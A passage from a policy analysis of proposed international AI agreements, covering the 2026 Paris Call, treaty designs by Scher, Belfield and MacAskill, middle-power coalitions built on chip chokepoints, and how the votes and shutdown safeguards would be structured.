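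Testing needs fewer members than restraint, at least for models that are already public, as the American and British assessment of China's Kimi K3 showed. But the network cannot demand access to unreleased models or stop a release if a test goes badly.

### The Paris Call

Membership in the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security of 9 November 2026 depended on willingness to sign. President Macron hosted the talks, which around 50 people attended, on the opening day of the Paris Peace Forum. *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (Prime Minister of Canada, 2026) lists six original signatories: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government of the Netherlands, 2026), published a day later, adds Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom.

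The company signatories changed as well. The Canadian list has ten, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral AI. The Dutch list has nine because it omits Sakana AI of Tokyo, without explanation. China, Google and Meta did not sign. The United States did not sign either, although Bessent took part in the talks, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* (2026).

The Call asks more of developers than any other text in the table. Companies commit to disclose their models' capabilities, limitations and known risks, and to have ways to shut down models under their control, including during training and internal use. Covering training and internal use could matter a great deal, since many governments' rules apply only once a company releases a model.

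Developers and governments could meet most of the other commitments without doing anything new. Developers support independent testing "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and "consistent with existing practices and arrangements". Governments promise confidential channels for whistleblowers, but on incident reporting they agree only to explore whether a cooperation mechanism would help. The text has no deadlines, common limits or penalties, which supports the French safety group CeSIA's complaint that it lacks teeth.

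The Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists verification among the areas that need immediate results, as does the official Dutch version. The official Canadian version mentions transparency, incident reporting and risk management but omits verification. An agreement on restraint would need to be consistent about verification in every version, because members would need to know whether they had promised to let others check on them.

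### A developer's signature without its home state

OpenAI and Anthropic have the most capable models, so their signatures connect the Paris Call to frontier development much more directly than those of its nine states do. The companies can carry out most of its promises themselves, because they decide which risks to disclose, which outside testers to admit and how to shut down a training run, normally without needing the US government's permission.

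At the Seoul summit in May 2024, 16 companies agreed to publish plans for managing severe risks from their most advanced models. China's Zhipu AI was among them, although the Chinese government did not sign the summit's main declaration. Most of the biggest American developers published plans by the February 2025 deadline. Several other companies missed it and faced no penalty. Public promises can therefore prompt companies that already intend to act, but they have less effect on reluctant ones.

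The Call does not require a halt, but the restraint model also shows what company signatures could achieve if it did. In September 2026, Google's best model scored slightly below Moonshot AI's Kimi K3. If only OpenAI and Anthropic stopped, Google and Moonshot would both catch up in around six months. If the US government stopped every American developer, Moonshot would still catch up in around six months. By those scores, American membership would add almost no delay beyond what the two companies could achieve by stopping on their own.

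It would make the six months more dependable, though. Google has the staff and chips to close a gap quickly, and a halt by the two signatories would then gain nothing. A home state can bind Google, Meta and companies that don't yet exist. A company's signature binds only that company, and may not do so for long if its investors see a rival pulling ahead.

American law might make the companies' promises partly enforceable. Consumer protection law forbids deceptive claims, so a regulator could act if a company advertised outside testing that it did not allow. But the regulator would be American, and the US government has not endorsed the Call. Phrases such as "where appropriate" would also make a broken promise hard to prove.

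In a few cases, a company and its home state both signed the Call: Mistral with France, Cohere with Canada, and the video company Synthesia with the United Kingdom. These governments could write the commitments into law and enforce them. But none of the three companies is near the frontier, so the commitments that states could most easily back apply to less important models.

A company's home state can also prevent it from keeping its promises. If the Paris Call had existed when the US government barred foreign nationals from Claude Fable 5 in June, Anthropic would have needed American permission to let French or Japanese evaluators test that model. Governments that rely on a developer's promise of access therefore need its home state to agree not to block that access, especially during an emergency, when they would most want to run their own tests.

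## Proposals that combine the two lists

Most published designs for an AI agreement need both the states with frontier developers and the states with chip chokepoints, but few give both a vote. Scher and colleagues would put the United States and China in charge. Belfield would begin with the United States and its chip suppliers. The philosopher William MacAskill also starts with American allies in Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), a plan for several governments to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) together. By AGI he means AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people can. Other writers propose that middle powers organise without the United States or China.

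The table shows who would decide in the four designs that include the United States.

| Design | Who decides | Place of the chokepoint states |
|---|---|---|
| Treaty to halt superintelligence (Scher and colleagues) | The United States and China, each with a veto | Members without a vote; Taiwan has a separate arrangement |
| Secure Chips Agreement (Belfield) | No voting rule | All four take part from the start |
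| US-led allied project (Belfield) | The United States | Partners whom Washington consults |
| International AGI project (MacAskill) | The United States on most matters; founders jointly on major ones | The Netherlands, Japan and South Korea are founders; Taiwan is not |

### A council of two

In the treaty drafted by Scher and colleagues, the United States and China could each block any decision by the executive council or by the technical body that runs inspections. The council might later admit states with "specific leverage over AI development", which describes the Netherlands and South Korea well, but the draft leaves their admission to negotiation. Until then, other members could attend some discussions by invitation. They could also suggest amendments, but the council would not have to adopt them and could amend the treaty without other members' consent.

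Under these rules, the chokepoint states would have to admit inspectors to their factories and stop making AI chips at any factory the inspectors could not monitor. The council could also cap the number of AI chips made each year. Sales of equipment for making AI chips, even between members, would need the consent of the whole council, so ASML would need China's agreement to equip a Samsung factory. South Korea's developers would need written approval from an American and a Chinese inspector at the site even for a training run a hundredth of the size of the treaty's limit.

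For Taiwan, Scher and colleagues suggest following the example of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which Taiwan complies with without being a party. The International Atomic Energy Agency inspects Taiwan's nuclear plants under a three-way agreement that includes the United States. But under the AI treaty, members would be expected to refuse to sell chipmaking equipment to non-members. Taiwan's arrangement would have to exempt TSMC from that rule, and China would probably want a say in how fast TSMC could expand.

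The chokepoint states still have reasons to enforce rules they don't write. Apart from South Korea's national programme, they have little frontier development to give up, and a halt would protect them from models they can't control. Only members could own large clusters of AI chips, or make the chips, without risking countermeasures, and the council's members would pay the regular budget. Most importantly, the chokepoint states would no longer have to fear Chinese retaliation for refusing to sell to outsiders, because China would have helped write the rules. A government that stayed out could face sanctions from the world's two largest economies.

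Chokepoint states would lose more than most members by leaving. A departing member would have to give 12 months' notice and then hand over or disable its large chip clusters and advanced chipmaking equipment. France would lose some data centres, but South Korea would lose the factories that made it valuable to the agreement. Because the clause takes away the chokepoint states' best threat, they would need to bargain for a vote before signing. The two leaders would give up less by granting a vote limited to production caps and equipment sales than by granting full seats, and the limited vote would cover the decisions that affect suppliers most.

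The MIRI Technical Governance Team says a common objection to the treaty is that countries outside it would build superintelligence anyway. The team replies that outsiders could not produce state-of-the-art AI hardware if the coalition included China, the United States and their close allies. Members would also ban imports of AI services from outsiders, and richer members would help poorer ones with the cost of compliance. This reply holds only if the hardware suppliers cooperate, which strengthens their claim to a vote.

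*The Closing Window* (2026) describes the politics behind such a plan, in which the United States and China reach an agreement and each brings in its allies. This would become harder if more states developed advanced AI or if fewer sided with either power. The bargain is also lopsided because all four chokepoint states are American partners, so the United States would bring in most of the chip supply and China very little. China's main protection against that imbalance would be its veto over equipment sales.

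### Suppliers first

Belfield thinks his Secure Chips Agreement needs the active participation of only five states: the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea. He expects them to join partly because of concern about China and their ties to Washington, which also brought them into the existing export controls. They would also want to prevent a "compute haven" from offering unregulated computing power, which could produce dangerous models and undercut their own regulated companies. That commercial motive is stronger for Japan and South Korea, which have developers to protect, than for the Netherlands.

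The proposal has no voting rule for the five, which would matter most if they disagreed about whether a buyer had earned the right to import chips. An international agency would set the safety standards and help check compliance, but Belfield thinks such an agency is more likely to consist of American allies than to include China. China might therefore need approval from an agency it did not belong to.

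Belfield considers three objections. The first is that export limits encourage smuggling. He replied in 2024 that most assessments found little of it, but Epoch AI later estimated that smuggled chips made up about a third of China's computing power. He also accepts that countries such as the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia might resent a division between approved and unapproved buyers, as many states resent the NPT. Finally, China could see the agreement as hostile. Belfield answers that existing controls cut China off completely, whereas his agreement would offer a way back. But by 2026 China could buy Nvidia's H200 chips under licence and pay a tariff, without certified AI regulation in return. China has less reason to accept safety rules in exchange for chips if it can also buy them without those rules.

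Even this agreement would rely heavily on American companies. Its chip registry could start with reports from only six firms, all based in the United States except TSMC. The other suppliers might benefit more from a later technical step described by Belfield, in which chips would begin a large training run only after several parties had approved it cryptographically. If the Dutch and South Korean governments each held a key, they could veto training, which their position in the supply chain doesn't otherwise let them do. Engineers would first have to develop such chips and make them secure.

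### Allied projects to build AGI

Belfield's second design is a joint project in which the United States, its allies and leading companies would train frontier models together. He considers unanimous decisions, one vote per state, and votes weighted by contribution. Each could cause deadlock or leave the United States outvoted, so he expects Washington to make the decisions and inform or consult the others. He compares the project to the F-35 fighter programme, in which allies that contributed more had better access to technology and contracts. Entry might require joining the Secure Chips Agreement.

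Allies would get their influence from being able to leave. They could combine Dutch and East Asian chipmaking, British and Canadian researchers, and cheap French or Scandinavian electricity in a project of their own. Belfield admits that this threat is weak, because the East Asian allies depend on the United States for their defence. He rates an allied project safer and more legitimate than one run by companies or a single government, but the least feasible of the three.

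MacAskill's plan does give allies votes. The founders are the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which already share intelligence, plus the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany for their roles in the chip supply chain. He leaves out Taiwan to make it easier for China to join later, although Taiwan could invest under the name "Chinese Taipei". Votes depend on shares in the project:

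| Shareholder | Share |
|---|---|
| United States | 52% |
| The other eight founders, together | 15% |
| All countries in good standing | 10% |
| For sale in stages to later members and companies | 23% |

Most decisions need a simple majority, so the United States could make them alone. Major decisions, such as when to deploy a model or release its weights, need two thirds of the votes and the agreement of two thirds of the founders.

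The first of those two tests would do little to restrain the United States at the start. If only the founders' shares carried votes, the United States would have 52 of 67, or 78 percent. If the shares reserved for countries in good standing also counted, it would have 52 of 77, still just over two thirds. Its share of the vote would fall below two thirds only as other governments bought shares, because companies can own shares but can't vote.

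The founders' test is therefore the real check. Six of the nine founders would have to agree, so four could block a decision. The Netherlands, Japan and South Korea would need one more founder, such as Germany, to do so. But the draft treaty text attached to the plan leaves out the founders' test and requires only two thirds of the votes. Under that text, the United States could initially control every decision.

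Physical safeguards might protect the smaller founders better than their votes would. Half of the project's data centres would be outside the United States, and each founding state's leaders could shut down any of them. The project would split each model's encrypted weights among the founders, so six of them would have to cooperate to unlock the model. MacAskill suspects the United States would reject the shutdown switches. A milder version would give each founder its own portion of the chips, which it could destroy if others broke the agreement.

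The United States would gain money, talent and a secure supply of chips from the project. The other founders would avoid being shut out of a technology that could leave them powerless. The suppliers could also threaten to withhold chips or equipment, or to sell them to China, if the United States tried to proceed alone. MacAskill acknowledges that governments would not consider such threats today, but argues that the threats might not need to be very credible, because his plan asks so little of the United States. Asking so little also limits what the suppliers would get for joining.

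One objection is that nine governments would be creating a monopoly over a technology that affects everyone. MacAskill agrees that this would be unjust to most of the world's population, but fears that the realistic alternative is one country deciding everything. He points to Intelsat, the satellite organisation that Western governments founded in 1964 with the United States as the dominant partner. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* notes that permanent agreements replaced the original ones in 1973 and capped any member's share of the votes at 40 percent.

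MacAskill proposes a similar revision within five years of the first AGI, or in 2045 if that comes sooner. The comparison with Intelsat is weakest here, because the United States could give up votes in Intelsat without losing much power, since satellites did not let it dominate its partners. A government that already controlled AGI would have far more to lose from renegotiating, so the smaller founders should try to settle the permanent terms before any government reaches that position.

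### Middle powers without the two leaders

*How middle powers may prevent the development of artificial superintelligence* proposes that outside states put pressure on the states leading in AI. Members would restrict exports of AI hardware and software to non-members and stop importing AI services from them. Each step toward superintelligence would trigger a penalty agreed in advance, from tighter export controls to complete economic isolation. In extreme cases, members would claim a right of self-defence. They would all act at once so that none faced retaliation alone.

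The agreement would take effect once its members represented at least 20 percent of the world's GDP and 20 percent of its population. The four chip states have roughly 7 percent of GDP and less than 3 percent of the population. Adding the rest of the European Union, the United Kingdom, Canada and Australia would easily meet the GDP condition but bring the population share to only about 10 percent, so the coalition would also need India or several other populous countries. Since neither condition concerns chips, the agreement could also start without the Netherlands or Taiwan, and its members would then have only ordinary trade pressure to use against a superpower.

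The proposal itself raises its most serious problem, which is that a superpower close to superintelligence might accept any temporary loss for a chance at permanent victory. Its answer is to act early, while trade and diplomacy could still be enough, and it concedes that a late coalition might need far more extreme measures. If pressure did work, each superpower would have a reason to join before the other, because the last one outside would be isolated. This incentive depends on the coalition being large before either superpower thinks the race is nearly over.

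#### Chips for frontier access

A post in Forethought's newsletter suggests a narrower bargain. Middle powers would keep supplying chips and supporting the United States against China. In return, their companies could buy American models on the same terms as US companies, and their armed forces would get comparable access. If Washington refused, the middle powers would threaten to sell chips and chipmaking equipment to China instead. Shutdown switches on American data centres would protect the deal after the United States had superintelligence and no longer needed its suppliers.

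This agreement would cover access and would not limit what anyone trains. It might even speed up the race by giving American developers a more dependable supply of chips. The post suggests that stronger middle powers could press both leaders to slow down, but it also lists war and reckless competition among the dangers of spreading power.

The threat to sell to China instead is hard to believe, given how much control US law has over Dutch machines and Taiwanese chips. Forethought accepts that such sales are far from what politicians would now support, but expects that to change as governments grasp what powerful AI means for their security. If the bargain failed, middle powers would demand that superintelligence be designed to refuse to help the United States crush them. The post concedes that, to be binding, this fallback would require the United States to give up power to an AI permanently,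 and that checking it would be like predicting the winner of a civil war.

#### Pooling chokepoints

Judith Dada proposed a bloc of middle powers in *The Economist* after the US government's order against Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. According to guywj's summary, the bloc would combine Dutch lithography, Korean memory and Japanese chipmaking equipment with Canadian and Norwegian energy, German industrial data and British expertise. The summary doesn't mention Taiwan. Without Taiwan, the bloc would lack its fastest means of pressure, which is halting TSMC's deliveries.

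guywj supports the idea but recognises that Washington might pick off members one by one. His reply is that the main alternative has the same weakness and costs much more. That alternative is a $500 billion joint frontier laboratory, described by the AI policy writer Anton Leicht, who doubts that governments would ever pay for it. A coalition built around existing chokepoints could serve as a cheap trial, and its institutions could run the laboratory later if members decided to build one. This is a fair argument for trying leverage first, but it gives no reason to expect the coalition to hold.

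The chip supply chain provides a better defence, because one member's serious refusal can disrupt it even after other members have settled with Washington. If Taiwan, the Netherlands and South Korea each had an independent 70 percent chance of giving in, the chance of all three giving in would be only 34 percent. In practice, each settlement would make the next more likely, since the last holdout would face all of Washington's pressure. To stay together, the coalition would probably have to compensate whichever member lost the most sales.

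Some countries may prefer a separate deal anyway. In an earlier post on middle-power strategy, Leicht advises them not to build frontier models and to concentrate on industries that AI can't easily replace. The Netherlands could offer Washington better access to chipmaking equipment, for example, while Germany or Japan could offer industrial capacity that advanced AI would make more productive. Each would ask for models, computing power and protection in return, and he expects the terms to get worse as AI becomes more important. A government that followed this advice would want to settle early, but a coalition would need it to hold off.

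#### Building a third frontier developer

*Can mid-sized economies come together to build frontier AI?*, published on the OECD's AI policy site, proposes that these countries share the cost of training a model and then run copies of it separately. This makes economic sense because training is a large fixed cost, while the cost of running the model depends on how much each country uses it. Running their own copies also lets countries avoid sending sensitive data abroad. The article's main precedents for sharing costs are CERN and Airbus. It recommends a few core sites and a fair division of costs and benefits, but does not specify a voting system.

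The main objection is scale, since the article itself puts Europe's share of the world's AI computing power at only 5 percent. The article replies that money and hardware aren't the only factors, because DeepSeek and Mistral built models close to the leading ones while spending less. Mistral is a weak example because its models are far behind the leading American ones.

The hardware for a single large training run is less of a problem. Europe plans five "gigafactories", each with more than 100,000 AI chips, by 2027. If those chips matched Nvidia's H100 and the sites could work together at 50 percent efficiency, they could complete a 10²⁶ FLOP run in less than three days. Experiments and everyday use would take much more computing power, and linking distant sites would slow the training. The project would also depend on American chip designs, so the US government could obstruct it before any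 training began.

Success would make an agreement on restraint harder. A strong third developer would shorten the delay that a US–China halt could achieve, unless its sponsors joined the halt. The sponsors might also use it to demand a part in the negotiations, and they would then have AI development of their own to restrain.

### Three possible structures

An agreement could put developer states and chokepoint states in one body, pair a small core of developer states with a separate supply agreement, or begin with the suppliers and admit China later. The table assumes that the United States, China and the four chip states are the governments that matter.

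| Structure | Main cost | Speed | Main threat to stability |
|---|---|---|---|
| One body for both groups | Each leader gives five other governments a say over its developers | Slowest, since six governments must agree at once | Deadlock |
| Developer core with a supply agreement | Suppliers carry out cut-offs that others may have decided | Moderate, since two governments can begin | The two agreements diverge |
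| Supply agreement that later admits China | Lost sales and Chinese retaliation | Fastest, since it builds on existing export controls | China replaces the inputs before it joins |

A single council would let its members trade everything in one negotiation, such as limits on Chinese training in exchange for Dutch chipmaking machines. But China would have little reason to accept majority votes when the other five members were the United States and its partners. The council would therefore have to decide by consensus, which gets harder with every added member. If each government independently approved nine in ten proposed changes, a council of two would adopt 81 percent of them and a council of six only 53 percent. Governments that often vote together would do better, but they would still have to agree repeatedly, because training limits need regular tightening as algorithms improve.

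A core of two, the United States and China, could start sooner. Scher and colleagues describe a gradual route in which the two countries first make a joint declaration, then notify each other of large training runs, and later test inspection methods that other countries could adopt. Meanwhile, the chokepoint states could write common export rules, with Taiwan taking part through its representative offices.

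A separate supply agreement could also fix a weakness in a council of two. Under the draft's general rule of consensus, an accused council member could block a finding against itself, leaving the other member to act alone or do nothing. Suppliers with their own right to examine the evidence could suspend chip sales, a much milder response than sabotage or an air strike. They would find it easier to cut off China than the United States because they depend so much on Washington. China would therefore want a promise that sales would continue as long as it complied, and the United States would have to agree not to block those sales under its own export laws.

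Starting with the suppliers requires the least new law, but it leaves China's developers unrestricted until China joins. Suppliers would lose Chinese customers from the first day, while the benefit of Chinese restraint might come years later or never. The offer of membership also loses value as Chinese factories improve, so it has to come while Beijing still wants foreign chips and machines.

Taiwan could be the hardest obstacle to admitting China. Belfield includes Taiwan from the start because his agreement needs TSMC, so Beijing would have to join a body in which Taiwan already had a place. MacAskill avoids that problem by keeping Taiwan out of the founding group, but his project then lacks formal commitments from the government that controls most advanced chip production. A side agreement with Taiwan would be a compromise between the two.

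China would also need to know what it had to do to join. The founders could publish the required safeguards, name the chips and equipment China could then buy, and set a deadline for their decision. Without such terms, any founder could keep adding conditions, and China would have good reason to spend its money on replacing the founders' products instead.
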